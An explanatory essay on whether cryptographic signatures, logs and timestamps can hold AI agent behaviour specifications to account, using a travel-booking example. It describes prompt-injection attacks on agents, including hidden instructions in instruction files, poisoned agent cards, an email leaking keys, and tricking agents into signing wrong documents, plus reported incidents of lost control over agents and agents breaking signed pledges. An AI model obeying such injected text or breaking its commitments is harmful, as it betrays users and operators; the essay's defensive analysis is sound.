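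Servers sometimes rewrite cards on purpose. AG2 lets a developer change the card for each request, for example to give a different description, and signs the new version automatically. Two customers can therefore receive different cards from the same agent, both with valid signatures. A customer who wants to rely on an auditor's review has to check that her card has the same hash as the one the auditor read.

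### What the reviewer sees and what the model receives

So far, the reader has been an ordinary program. A language model receives the specification as one part of a longer input, the prompt, which other software puts together. In simplified form:

$$x = \mathrm{tok}(\mathrm{template}(\mathrm{trim}(S), F, M))$$

$S$ is the signed specification, $F$ is any files and web pages that the software fetches, and $M$ is the conversation so far. The software may trim the specification to save space. It then arranges all three according to a template and converts the result to a sequence of tokens, $x$. The model receives $x$, but the signature covers only $S$.

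Even $S$ may contain more than a reviewer sees. Unicode includes characters that have no visible shape, and a web page or document viewer may hide comments and formatting codes. The model can receive all of these as tokens. JCS preserves invisible characters, and so does signing the exact bytes. A 2026 internet draft on signed records by Mih and Sokolov includes a security warning headed "Preimages Are Bytes, Not Renderings", where a preimage is the input to a hash.

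Coding assistants are an obvious target because they read instruction files that developers copy from one another. In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security showed that invisible characters in these files could carry instructions that human reviewers would miss but that two popular assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, would follow when writing code. A signature would not have helped if the developer had reviewed the visible text and then signed the file, because the genuine signature would have covered the hidden instructions too.

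This problem is fairly easy to reduce. Before signing, the travel company can run a program that lists every invisible character in the file and rejects any unexpected ones. The program can't reject them all, because Persian and several Indian scripts need some for correct spelling. The customer's software can run the same check on the text it downloads.

The template matters because it marks which text comes from the developer and which comes from the user. If a programming error puts the travel company's rules in the user's part, the model receives the same words, but they have less authority, at least under a ranking like OpenAI's chain of command. Templates can also add text, such as the date, a list of tools or a default instruction.

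Trimming can remove or change rules in the text the agent reads, while the signature on the original file stays valid. A model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once, so the software has to shorten long conversations. If it drops the oldest text first, a specification at the start may be among the first text removed. Some agents replace old text with a summary, and "never pay more than $500 without asking" might become "keep costs reasonable".

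A signature also doesn't cover the pages that a specification links to. Suppose the passport rule allows the agent to give the number only to companies on a linked list of carriers. The signature covers the list's web address but not its contents, so whoever controls the page can add a company later. The sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* links to documentation in the same way. The travel company could make the signature cover the list by putting the list's hash next to the link, but it would then have to sign a new specification whenever the list changed.

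Other text in the conversation can also conflict with the signed rules. An agent that books travel reads hotel pages, emails and other agents' cards, any of which may contain text written to look like instructions. Ghumare describes two attacks that use agent cards, drawing on work by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, called "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. Checking the card's signature against the trusted agent's key stops this.

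In "context poisoning", an attacker puts instructions in the card's descriptions or example requests, and the client's software copies them into its model's prompt. A signature gives little protection against this, because attackers can sign their cards with their own keys. Ghumare advises treating every card as untrusted input.

An operator can save the full prompt for each request and test whether the signed text appears complete and unaltered in the developer's part of it. This would catch trimming, summaries and template errors, but not contradictions of the rules elsewhere in the prompt. The customer would also need separate evidence that the operator's server used the saved prompt.

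### The same words with different meanings

Suppose all of this goes well, and the model receives exactly the text that the customer read. They may still understand it differently.

Even the $500 rule can be read in several ways. The agent might book a $300 outbound flight and a $300 return flight without asking, treating each as a separate trip. It might leave taxes out of the total, or apply the limit to each passenger. The company can settle these points by defining "trip" and "pay" in the specification, and the signature will then cover the definitions.

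"Always give honest advice" is harder to interpret. If the agent recommends the hotel that pays the company the highest commission, and everything it tells the customer about the hotel is true, the company might call that honest advice and the customer might not. Canonicalisation guarantees that both see the same four words, but the model's understanding of those words comes from its training, which the signed file doesn't contain, so two models could read the same specification and treat the commission differently.

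The company could add that honest advice includes disclosing commissions, and give examples of good and bad answers. That would rule out the most obvious misreading, but it would also raise the question of whether a line at the bottom of the booking page counts as disclosure.

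## Who holds the signing key, and what if it is stolen or misused?

All the checks so far compare a text with a key, so a thief who has the travel company's private key can sign a specification with a $5,000 limit, and the customer's software will report a valid signature. The customer therefore depends on the company to protect its key, and she can't see how well it does this.

### The life of a key

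Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe the states a key passes through. For the travel company, they would look roughly like this:

1. **Generation.** The company generates a key pair, ideally inside a hardware device that never releases the private key. Its server sends the device a hash and gets a signature back.
2. **Binding to a name.** A certificate authority checks who the company is and issues a certificate for the public key. Barker and Barker note that the strength of the whole system often depends on this identity check.
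3. **Use.** The company signs documents and records each use of the key.
4. **Rotation.** From time to time it switches to a new key pair, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.
5. **Suspension.** It can suspend the key while it investigates a possible theft, or while the employee responsible is on leave. Signatures dated within the suspension are invalid.
6. **Revocation.** If it suspects that someone has the private key, it tells everyone to stop trusting the key pair and destroys its own copy.
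7. **Expiry.** If nothing goes wrong, it destroys the private key at the end of the planned period. It keeps the public key available for as long as anyone needs to check old signatures.

Storing the signing key in a hardware device prevents it from being copied, but an intruder on the company's server can still use the device to produce signatures until the company cuts off the intruder's access.

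Revocation is disruptive because it affects genuine signatures as well as forged ones. On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The workflow had access to the signing certificate. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the malware probably failed to obtain the certificate because of the order in which the job ran its steps, but the company treated it as stolen. OpenAI still delayed the revocation, scheduling it for 8 May, because it could make Macs block genuine apps the first time users opened them.

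OpenAI could wait to revoke its old certificate because Apple separately checks Mac apps, a process called notarization, and the two companies had blocked notarization of new apps signed with that certificate. A behaviour specification usually has no second check like this. If the travel company delays revocation by a month, a thief can sign specifications throughout that month.

### Signatures from before a theft

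Suppose a thief copies the travel company's key on 10 March and the company finds out on 2 April. The customer has a signed specification dated 15 January that she needs for a dispute about a February booking. But the thief can also write "15 January" at the top of a document, and his signature will be just as valid as the company's.

Barker and Barker would let her rely on the old signature in two cases: someone has physically protected it since before the theft, or it comes with a reliable timestamp. In both cases she needs evidence of time that the thief could not have produced with the stolen key. Let $t_e$ be the earliest time at which such evidence shows that the signature existed, and $t_c$ the earliest time at which the thief could have had the key. She can keep the signature if

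$$t_e < t_c$$

The timestamp should come from someone other than the signer, and it should cover the signature as well as the text. A timestamp on the text alone shows only that the text existed by that time, and someone who stole the key could have signed it later.

The company may also not know when the key was stolen ($t_c$). The thief may have had it for months before the company noticed, so the company has to pick the earliest plausible date and treat every signature after that as invalid. A dishonest company could claim that the key was stolen in early January to escape a promise it signed later that month. A timestamp can't disprove that claim, although the company would have to explain why it kept using the key.

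### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore, the software-signing service mentioned earlier, deals with theft by making keys that are useful for only a few minutes. Sigstore's *Security model* calls them ephemeral keys. If an employee of the travel company signed the specification this way, the process would be:

1. She logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed token that confirms who she is.
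2. Her software generates a key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to her identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
4. Her software signs the specification.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed record of the time.
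6. It discards the private key.

The customer's software must already store the identity that may sign for the travel company. It then checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to that identity and logged it, that the signature matches the text, and that Rekor's recorded time falls before the certificate expired and after it took effect. Someone who recovers the private key a day later can't use it, because Rekor would record a time after the certificate had expired. The company rarely needs to revoke anything, and every signature comes with evidence of when it was made.

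But now whoever can log in as the employee can sign as the employee. Sigstore has published an analysis of what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The signer's account | Sign anything that the account may sign |
| The identity provider | Sign as anyone who logs in through it |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates for any identity, and so sign as anyone |
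| Fulcio's certificate log | Make valid certificates look missing, show different records to different users, block new certificates |
| Rekor | Change recorded times so that signatures made after expiry look valid, or deny that genuine signatures exist |
| The monitors that watch a log | Nothing on their own, but tampering with that log may then go unnoticed |
| The root keys | Replace any of Sigstore's own services |

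An account takeover is probably the most likely of these, and Sigstore can't detect it because the login looks genuine. The false certificate appears in a public log, but Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for anyone, so the travel company has to check it for certificates in its own name that it never requested.

The root keys vouch for the keys of all the other services. Sigstore has five, held offline by people at different organisations and in different places, and any change to the top-level keys needs signatures from three of them. This is called threshold signing. If each holder has an independent probability $p$ of losing a key to a thief in a given year, the probability that the thief gets at least three is

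$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For an invented $p$ of 5%, this comes to about 0.12%. Sigstore can also carry on if two holders lose their keys. However, the formula assumes the thefts are independent. If all five holders used the same flawed device, a thief could steal every key with one method, which is a good reason to spread the keys across organisations.

The root keys also let Sigstore recover from most of the failures in the table. If someone takes over Fulcio, the holders of the root keys can revoke its key and state when the compromise began, so that earlier signatures stay valid. If an attacker has the root keys, Sigstore's administrators can't recover without regaining control of them.

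The travel company could also use a threshold, requiring two of three managers to sign each specification. That would have stopped the dishonest employee who slipped a $5,000 version into the folder for nightly signing, if the managers had read it before signing.

### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of open-source programming libraries, with valid signed records of where they came from. The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's release process, so they did not need a long-lived signing key or a fault in Sigstore.

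TanStack publishes its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. When a project releases a package through an automated workflow, npm can attach provenance, an attestation that names the source repository and the workflow that built the package. The workflow proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub, and Sigstore issues it a signing certificate.

SLSA, an open project that defines security levels for building software, has described the attack in three steps:

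1. TanStack had a workflow that measured the size of proposed code changes. Because of a configuration mistake, it ran outsiders' code with the trust that GitHub gives to the project's own code. The attacker proposed a change and so got malicious code to run.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different workflows share to save time.
3. Later, the genuine release workflow loaded the cache. The malicious code searched the memory of the running process, took the identity token and published directly to npm, which bypassed the workflow's own rules about when to publish.

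The attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Although the TanStack packages were malicious, their provenance accurately named the repository, workflow and code branch.

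According to SLSA, npm's provenance meets only Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Several reports said that the packages carried valid attestations at Level 3, which made it look as if Level 3 had failed. Level 3 also requires isolation, meaning that one build must not be able to plant false entries in another's cache, reach the platform's signing secrets or otherwise influence a later build. TanStack's setup allowed all three.

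SLSA is right about its levels, but that wouldn't have helped someone installing a package, because the malicious packages' attestations were indistinguishable from genuine ones and a valid signature didn't show whether the build service isolated its builds. Level 3 would have blocked this route, but it doesn't cover the configuration mistake that let the attacker in or check whether the source code is malicious. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

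A stricter check of the provenance would not have caught the attack either, because the expected workflow had run. Both runs that published malicious packages failed because a test step detected a problem, but by then the packages were already out. Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded, but SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

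The attack also put conventional signing keys at risk. It reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, code repositories that held the signing certificates for the company's iOS, macOS and Windows apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign that anyone misused the certificates, but OpenAI had to replace them, about five weeks after it announced an earlier replacement prompted by the Axios incident. OpenAI had introduced new protections after that incident, but they had not yet reached the two devices.

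### A specification from an automated pipeline

Some developers now propose to sign agent cards in the same way. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), published three months after the TanStack attack, describes a GitHub workflow that signs each card through Sigstore and attaches SLSA provenance. Red Hat promotes the workflow as having no permanent key, so there is "nothing to rotate, nothing to store in a vault, nothing to leak". That is true of the private key, but the workflow still has an identity token. This token, which Red Hat's *Keyless signing library for A2A Agent Cards using Sigstore and SLSA provenance* takes from the build environment, is the same kind of credential that leaked at TanStack.

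Suppose the travel company signs its specification with such a workflow, and an attacker plants code in a shared cache. The figure in the repository is still $500, but the planted code changes it to $5,000 just before the release workflow signs the file. The certificate names the company's own repository and workflow, and the customer's software accepts it.

A specification is easier to check against its source than a software package is. Checking a package means rebuilding it from its source code, which can be difficult, but a specification is usually a text file. The provenance identifies the exact version of the repository, so anyone with access to it can compare the signed file with the original and notice the extra zero. To avoid a mismatch, the attacker would have to change the repository too, where a reviewer might see the change.

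Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (May 2026) had proposed a different arrangement, in which the server that runs the agent gets a key when it starts and signs the card itself. This prevents an impostor elsewhere on the network from presenting the card as its own. But if a compromised pipeline has already put an altered card on the genuine server, the server will sign it. The August design therefore checks both the pipeline that produced the card and the server that presents it.

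Even with enforcement on, the software in the August design accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature, so that teams can adopt the system gradually. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore leave the signature off, and only the check on the server would remain.

Automatic signing makes sense for software that changes every day. A behaviour specification changes less often, so the travel company could reasonably ask a person to read each new version and sign it with a hardware key.

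### Who ought to sign?

It depends on the statement. A signature is more informative if the signer controls what the statement describes, or has checked it.

One company often trains the model and another operates the agent. The travel company may well rent its model from a large developer. That developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but it doesn't write the travel company's instructions or run its payment software. The travel company does both, so it should sign the three rules. The developer could sign a separate statement about the model.

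An auditor can sign a statement about the tests it ran. SLSA recommends a similar arrangement for software, in which a trusted verifier examines many attestations and signs one summary so that users don't have to repeat the work. The auditor has less reason than the travel company to report favourably on the agent, although the company may be paying for the audit. Relying on one auditor also makes its key an attractive target. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier identity scheme on these grounds. In that scheme, an outside issuer vouches for an agent's model, and an attacker who takes over the issuer can vouch for a swapped model without being detected by any check while the agent runs.

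The agent itself is always available to sign its own specification, but it is a poor choice because other people's text can influence what it does with the key. It may still need a key to identify itself to other agents. The framework of Ramil and colleagues keeps the agent's key separate from a delegation that ties its actions to an accountable person.

### When the agent can use the key

According to Sambrook and Sovio's *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (August 2026), instructions in a single email made OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, leak private keys in under five minutes. Their design moves the key into a hardware device, so the agent can request signatures but can't read the key.

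That leaves what security engineers call a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using authority that the attacker lacks. If a web page persuades the agent to request a signature on the wrong document, the device can't tell this request from an honest one. Sambrook and Sovio therefore put several checks in front of the device:

- Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator can register the hash of the document to be signed. The software then refuses to sign any other document.
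- If the operator can't know the document in advance, the software asks a person to approve the request.
- A second language model compares the request with what the user originally asked for. It sees details such as the file name and size, but not the document's text.

In tests of the design on three models that tend to follow injected instructions, attacks succeeded in 18.1% of the 144 trials without the checks and in none of the 144 with them. In 108 of the trials without the checks, the key was out of the agent's reach, but the attacker still got an unwanted signature in 18. In the other 36, the key was in an ordinary file, and the attacker obtained it in eight.

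The hash comparison and the hardware produced the perfect score, and the second model contributed little. In a separate test, the user asked for a signature on `contract.txt` and the attacker substituted another file. The second model caught every substitution when the file had an unrelated name. When the attacker named it `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the model blocked none of the requests in 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no guarantee should depend on the second model.

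The evidence for human approval is weaker than the headline result suggests. In the attack tests without a registered hash, nobody answered the approval requests, and the software blocked them when they timed out. In the harmless tasks, the test software approved the requests automatically. The experiments show that the system stops and asks, but not how often a busy person would approve `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`.

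The design also assumes a trustworthy operating system and no physical attack on the device. Most of the tests used a software simulation of the security chip, though the functional tests also passed on a real one.

For a fixed specification, the travel company could register the hash before the agent starts, so that the agent could sign only that text. This doesn't work for promises that the agent writes during a conversation. Suppose the agent signs "I will ask you before I pay more than $500" at the customer's request. The signature shows that something with access to the key signed those words. A hotel's web page might get the agent to sign the opposite five minutes later, and that signature would be equally valid. Even if nobody interferes, the agent can sign the pledge and then break it.

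### Binding the key's owner to the code

A different approach is to stop treating the key as the agent's identity. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a thief with an agent's key can run a malicious program and sign its output as the genuine agent. In their system the identity includes a commitment $C_P$ to the agent's program $P$, which works much like a hash of the code. The agent has to prove that this program produced its output $y$ from its public and private inputs:

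$$P(x_{pub}, x_{prv}) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Commit}(P) = C_P$$

It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A thief who has the key but runs a different program can't produce a valid proof. A session goes through three phases:

1. The program compares the user's face with a stored template and proves that the two are similar enough.
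2. It proves that its configuration matches a hash that the owner registered on a blockchain.
3. At each turn of the conversation, it proves that it carried out the step correctly. Each proof also verifies the one before, so nobody can drop, repeat or reorder steps.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on an ordinary Apple M1 computer. Each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check. That wait may be tolerable for a $600 booking but would be annoying in a chat about hotels.

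The paper claims that the proofs guarantee both the user's identity and the integrity of the code. The claim about the code seems stronger. The threat model allows the attacker to control the computer that runs the agent, but the face proof only requires two sets of measurements that resemble each other, and neither has to come from a live camera. An attacker who finds the stored template on that computer could apparently submit it as the new photograph, and it would match perfectly.

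The proofs about the code also don't cover the language model, which runs on another company's servers. The prototype treats each reply as outside data, and the design adds a proof that the reply came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way. For the travel agent, these proofs together could show that the registered program sent the $500 rule to the model provider and processed the reply correctly. They would still be valid if the provider had switched to a different model.

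## Can a developer be held to a specification it has published?

In February, the agent bought the customer a $1,400 ticket without asking. When she complains in June, the travel company points to a specification with a $2,000 limit and claims it has applied all year. If she kept the signed file she downloaded in February, she can show anyone that a $500 limit was signed with the company's key. She couldn't have produced that signature herself, so the company would have to admit that it changed the rule or claim that somebody misused its key.

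The best case for signing is that the signature makes it hard for the company to deny what it published, although it didn't make the agent ask.

The date inside the file is good evidence against the developer, which wrote it, but weak evidence in the developer's favour, because the developer can write any date it likes. To prove that it had a rule by a given date, the developer needs evidence from someone else.

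### Committing to a hidden text

Sometimes a developer wants to fix a text before showing it to anyone. The travel company might want to keep its spending limit secret for a year, since hotels that knew the limit could set their prices just below it. It can publish a hash of the specification now and the text later. Such a hash commitment should have two properties:

- **Binding:** the company can't later reveal a different text that fits the published hash.
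- **Hiding:** nobody can work out the text from the hash before the company reveals it.

SHA-256 provides binding, because nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. It doesn't provide hiding if the text is easy to guess. Suppose a hotel knows every word of the specification except the limit, which it knows is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 10,000. It can hash the specification with a limit of $1, compare the result with the published hash, and then try $2, $3 and so on until the hashes match. This takes at most 10,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second.

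To prevent this, the company picks a random 128-bit value $r$, puts it in front of the text $m$, and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The company keeps $r$ secret until it reveals the text. The hotel now has to guess $r$ as well, which gives $2^{128} \times 10^4$ combinations, or about $3.4 \times 10^{42}$. At a trillion hashes per second, trying them all would take around $10^{23}$ years. The company has to fix the length of $r$ in advance so that it can't later pretend that the first few characters of the text belonged to $r$.

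Designers can easily overlook the random value. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that expired in October 2026, proposed a format for records of agents' actions in which the operator removes sensitive values and keeps their SHA-256 hashes. None of the format's four fields for each removed value holds a random number. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, and a graphics card can hash them all in under a second. Unless the operator adds randomness some other way, anyone who gets the record could recover the passport number.

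### Committing to every answer

Binding applies to each commitment separately, and nothing limits how many a company makes. The travel company could write twenty specifications, with limits from $500 to $10,000 in steps of $500, and quietly post each hash in a different place in January. When the customer complains about her $1,400 ticket, the company reveals the $1,500 version and proves that its hash dates from January. The proof is genuine but worthless as evidence, since the company would have had a convenient version ready for any fare up to $10,000.

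A company can use the same trick to fake a prediction of its agent's score on a test of 200 bookings. Before the test, it commits separately to each of the 201 possible scores, and afterwards it reveals only the commitment to the right one.

Customers can limit selective disclosure by accepting only commitments that appear in a public log under the company's name. If the company logged twenty commitments and revealed one specification, customers would see all twenty entries, though not their contents, and could ask about the other nineteen. They could also insist that the company reveal every commitment by a set date, and hold any it leaves unrevealed against it. But the company might use a subsidiary's name or a second log, so customers have to settle beforehand which names and logs count.

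### Timestamps

The simplest outside evidence of time is a trusted timestamp. The company sends the hash $h$ of its document to a timestamping service, which adds the current time $t$ and signs the pair:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_S}(h, t)$$

Anyone with the service's public key can check $\tau$, and the service never sees the document. The timestamp shows that the document existed by time $t$. The document might be much older, and the company might never have published it or given it to the agent. To show that a text is not older than a certain date, its writer can include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the previous day's closing share prices.

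All of this relies on the service's clock being accurate and its operator being honest. An operator who colludes with the company, or a thief who has the service's key, can sign any date. A public log reduces the need for trust because it fixes the order of entries. To backdate a document, the log's operator would have to insert it among entries that other people have already seen.

### How a transparency log works

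Most transparency logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. In a simplified example with eight entries, $e_0$ to $e_7$, the operator hashes each entry to get $h_0$ to $h_7$, then hashes these in pairs, so that $h_{01} = H(h_0, h_1)$. It keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This is the root, $R_8$, which changes if anyone alters any entry. The operator signs and publishes the root.

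An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. If the travel company's specification is the last entry, $e_7$, the operator sends the customer $h_6$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{0123}$. Her software hashes the specification to get $h_7$ and computes

$$h_{67} = H(h_6, h_7), \qquad h_{4567} = H(h_{45}, h_{67}), \qquad R_8 = H(h_{0123}, h_{4567})$$

If the result matches the signed root, the specification is in the log. This check needs three hashes for a log of eight entries and only twenty for a log of a million.

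A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had four entries, $R_4 = h_{0123}$. The operator sends her $h_{4567}$, and she checks that

$$H(R_4, h_{4567}) = R_8$$

If the operator had changed or deleted one of the first four entries, it could not feasibly find a value that makes the equation hold.

However, a dishonest operator can keep two trees. It might show regulators a tree containing the $500 version and show the customer one containing the $2,000 version. Each tree has valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so people can only detect this by comparing the roots they received. Sigstore assumes that several monitors watch each of its logs and compare roots with one another. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove to anyone that it cheated.

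Merkle trees also give the travel company a better way to hide its alternatives. It can build a private tree of a thousand specifications and log only the root, which looks like a commitment to a single specification. Later it can reveal whichever version it likes, with a proof of ten hashes. Customers should therefore require the revealed text and its random value to hash directly to the logged value.

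### SCITT

In June 2026, the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a general design for logs of signed statements. The design is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, and is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. A companion document on how programs should communicate with such a log was still with the editors that summer, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. Microsoft documents a service with the same main parts.

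The architecture is meant for software supply chains, but the log treats the content of a statement as opaque, so a behaviour specification would fit. The travel company would use it like this:

1. It signs the specification together with a header that names the company as issuer and the travel agent as subject.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which is itself in the log.
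3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a signed proof of registration. (SCITT calls this a receipt, but it has nothing to do with the records of agents' actions that go by the same name.)
4. The company attaches the proof to the file. The customer can check it without contacting the log.

If the text is too large or too sensitive to send, the company can register a hash of it. If the text is guessable, the company should add a random value before hashing it.

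Birkholz and colleagues write that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer." An issuer can register false statements, refuse to register any, or register some and hold others back. To counter selective registration, they say customers should reject any statement without a proof of registration from a log they trust. A customer who checks would then reject the travel company's nineteen spare versions, unless the company had registered them too.

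Emirdag's claim that SCITT guarantees that nobody can show two parties different versions of the same records seems too strong. The architecture requires every log to present one sequence of statements to everyone, but it leaves the security of particular log designs out of scope. The proof of registration must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A dishonest operator could show different parties different sequences, and someone would have to compare copies of the log to catch it.

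Even an honest operator may have to remove log entries. If someone steals its signing key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. So the customer should keep her own copy of anything she may need later.

### An old version with a valid signature

A signature on an old specification remains valid after the company replaces that specification. Suppose the January version let the agent give passport numbers to hotels, and the March version allowed it to share them only with the carrier. If the January version is still on the travel company's server, an attacker can substitute it for the March version, and the agent's software will accept the signature. The company could also mislead customers by leaving an old, stricter version on its website while the agent works from a looser one.

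The usual defence is to put a version number and an expiry date in the signed text. The software that reads the file remembers the highest version number it has seen, $v_{max}$, and accepts version $v$ at time $t$ only if

$$v \ge v_{max} \quad \text{and} \quad t < t_{exp}$$

The version number protects software that has already received the newer file. A new customer's software has no earlier number to compare, so only the expiry date protects it. If each signature lasts seven days, an attacker can use an old version for at most a week after the company last signed it. The software should also store the hash of the version it accepted, because the company could sign two different texts and call both version 7.

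Short expiry dates mean the company has to sign every week even if nothing has changed, and if it forgets, its customers' software will reject a specification that is still current. Frequent signing also tempts the company to keep the key on a server, which is less safe than having a person sign with a hardware key. The company can avoid this by using two keys. A manager signs each new specification with the hardware key, and a server uses a different key to sign a short daily note with the current version number and hash. A thief with the server's key could keep an old version in use but could not sign a new one. Sigstore distributes its own keys through a framework that also checks freshness, so users can detect an attacker who blocks their updates.

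These measures stop outsiders from reusing an old file, but they can't stop the company from signing strict rules every day and giving the agent different ones.

A log doesn't solve the problem automatically, because the inclusion proof for the January version stays valid too. The customer's software has to look for later entries with the same issuer and subject. It also still needs the version numbers because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, the log may not list entries in the order the company signed them.

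### Legal effect

An electronic seal is the corporate counterpart of a person's electronic signature. Under Article 35 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), a court can't refuse a seal as evidence solely because it is electronic or isn't a *qualified* seal. A qualified seal is the highest grade and requires a certified device and a qualified certificate. The law presumes that data with a qualified seal is intact and that its stated origin is correct. The amended text in force since May 2024, which appears in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals* (2024), keeps both rules.

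The presumption doesn't cover whether a sealed statement is true. If the travel company puts a qualified seal on the statement "our agent always asks before paying more than $500", the company would have to rebut the presumption to deny that the statement is its own, but the customer would still have to show that the agent didn't ask. In the access-control logic described earlier, the presumption establishes only "the company says $s$". Most signatures on agent cards are probably not qualified seals, so a court could consider them but would not have to presume anything.

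Some US laws penalise the false statement itself. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies its strictest rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

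SB 53 would not help our customer. The travel company rents its model, and a catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires a framework describing how the developer assesses and controls risks, which is a different document from a behaviour specification.

General consumer law covers more, and two states have used it to sue OpenAI. California sued on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public-nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state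 seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, among other remedies, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued under that state's law against deceptive trade practices.

A similar law could apply to the travel company if it falsely advertised that its agent always asks, whether or not it signed the advertisement. A bare list of rules is a harder case, because it contains no claim about what the agent does. A signed statement that the agent follows the rules would give a customer more to rely on in court.

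Recent disputes have been about what a developer did or what its published text meant, rather than which text it published. The California case is largely about what happened inside OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fortune (2026) reported in February that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI rejected this reading, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Both sides were reading the same document, so a signature on it would not have resolved the dispute.

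### Is a dated web page enough?

It may well be possible to hold the largest developers to their published specifications without signatures. OpenAI keeps old versions of the Model Spec at dated addresses, so Mowshowitz could compare the October 2026 revision with its predecessor. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a public dashboard that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the same group spotted the removal of some of these commitments, apparently made without notice. With so many independent copies, a famous company can't plausibly deny an old text.

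Hardly anyone monitors the travel company, so there may be no archived copy of its specification, and its website can show different text to different visitors. The encrypted connection lets the customer's browser check that the page comes from the company's server, but it doesn't give her lasting evidence. Her computer and the server share the keys that protect the messages, so she could have forged any recording of them. A screenshot is even easier to fake. For a small company, or for a card that a server generates for one customer, the signed file may be the only good evidence of what the company published.

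Hashing could also help large developers with the parts of a document they don't publish. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from its framework if it describes what it left out, as far as it safely can, and keeps the original for five years. If a dispute arises in the fourth year, the Attorney General has to trust that the original in the company's files is the one it redacted. The developer could remove that doubt by publishing, alongside the redacted version, a hash of the full text combined with a random value. This would add only one line to the page, but the law doesn't require it.

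## Is the running agent the one that the specification describes?

Even if the specification that the customer saved in February still applies word for word in June, the agent may have changed a good deal. The agent consists of a model, whose weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) determine how it responds to a prompt, plus a system prompt, tools, a memory of earlier conversations and the software that connects them. The company can replace any of these without changing the signed file.

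| Part of the agent | A change that leaves the signature valid |
|---|---|
| Weights | The company switches to a cheaper model |
| System prompt | A developer adds "close the sale quickly" below the three rules |
| Tools | The agent gets a second payment tool, which the $500 check doesn't cover |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that this customer doesn't mind paying more |
| Surrounding software | An update stops passing the agent's questions on to the customer |

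The travel company's three rules don't mention any of these parts. An agent card lists skills, an address and a version number, but the company chooses the version number and can rebuild everything behind a skill called "books flights" without changing the card. The company could sign a more exact specification that gives the model's version, a hash of the system prompt and a list of tools. The customer would then know what should be running, but would still need evidence that the running agent matches it.

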